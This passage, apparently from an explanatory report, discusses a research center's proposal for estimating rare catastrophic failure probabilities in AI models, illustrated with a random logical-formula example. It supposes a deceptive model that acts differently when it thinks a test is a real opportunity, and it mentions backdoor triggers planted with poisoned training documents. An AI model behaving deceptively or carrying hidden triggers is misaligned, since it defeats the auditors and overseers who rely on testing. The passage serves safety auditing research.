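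That estimate is correct as an average over many such functions, but it is wrong for each individual one. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the auditor needs to know which of the two kinds of function the model is, and the estimate can't distinguish them because it is the same for both.

The Center replies that an estimate only has to use the information that went into producing the model. Suppose a model acts catastrophically when its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 clauses, each an "or" of three different variables or their negations. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If the formula was chosen at random, the probability of catastrophe, averaged over all such formulas, is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This average is correct even though it may be infeasible to find out whether any input satisfies this particular formula.

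If training selected the formula to be easy to satisfy, that estimate could be far too low. For example, if one variable appears un-negated in 20 of the clauses, setting it to true satisfies all 20. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 12 in a million. Enough information to select the formula was available during training, so the Center hopes that a second process, running alongside training with a similar amount of computation, could collect that information and use it to correct the estimate.

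A rough estimate may be enough for the case that most concerns the Center, a model that misbehaves deliberately. An honest model is very unlikely to produce a complex catastrophic plan by accident. A deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its probability of catastrophe under test conditions should be much higher than an honest model's, even if it is still too small to detect by sampling.

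The reply is most convincing when the developer controls the whole training process. If someone plants a trigger with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger phrase is in the training data, and an algorithm that follows training could in principle take it into account. The reply is much less convincing for the signature backdoor, because an auditor who receives only the finished model has no training record. Even a developer with a complete record cannot yet apply this method, because nobody has an algorithm that builds the necessary explanation for a trained language model.
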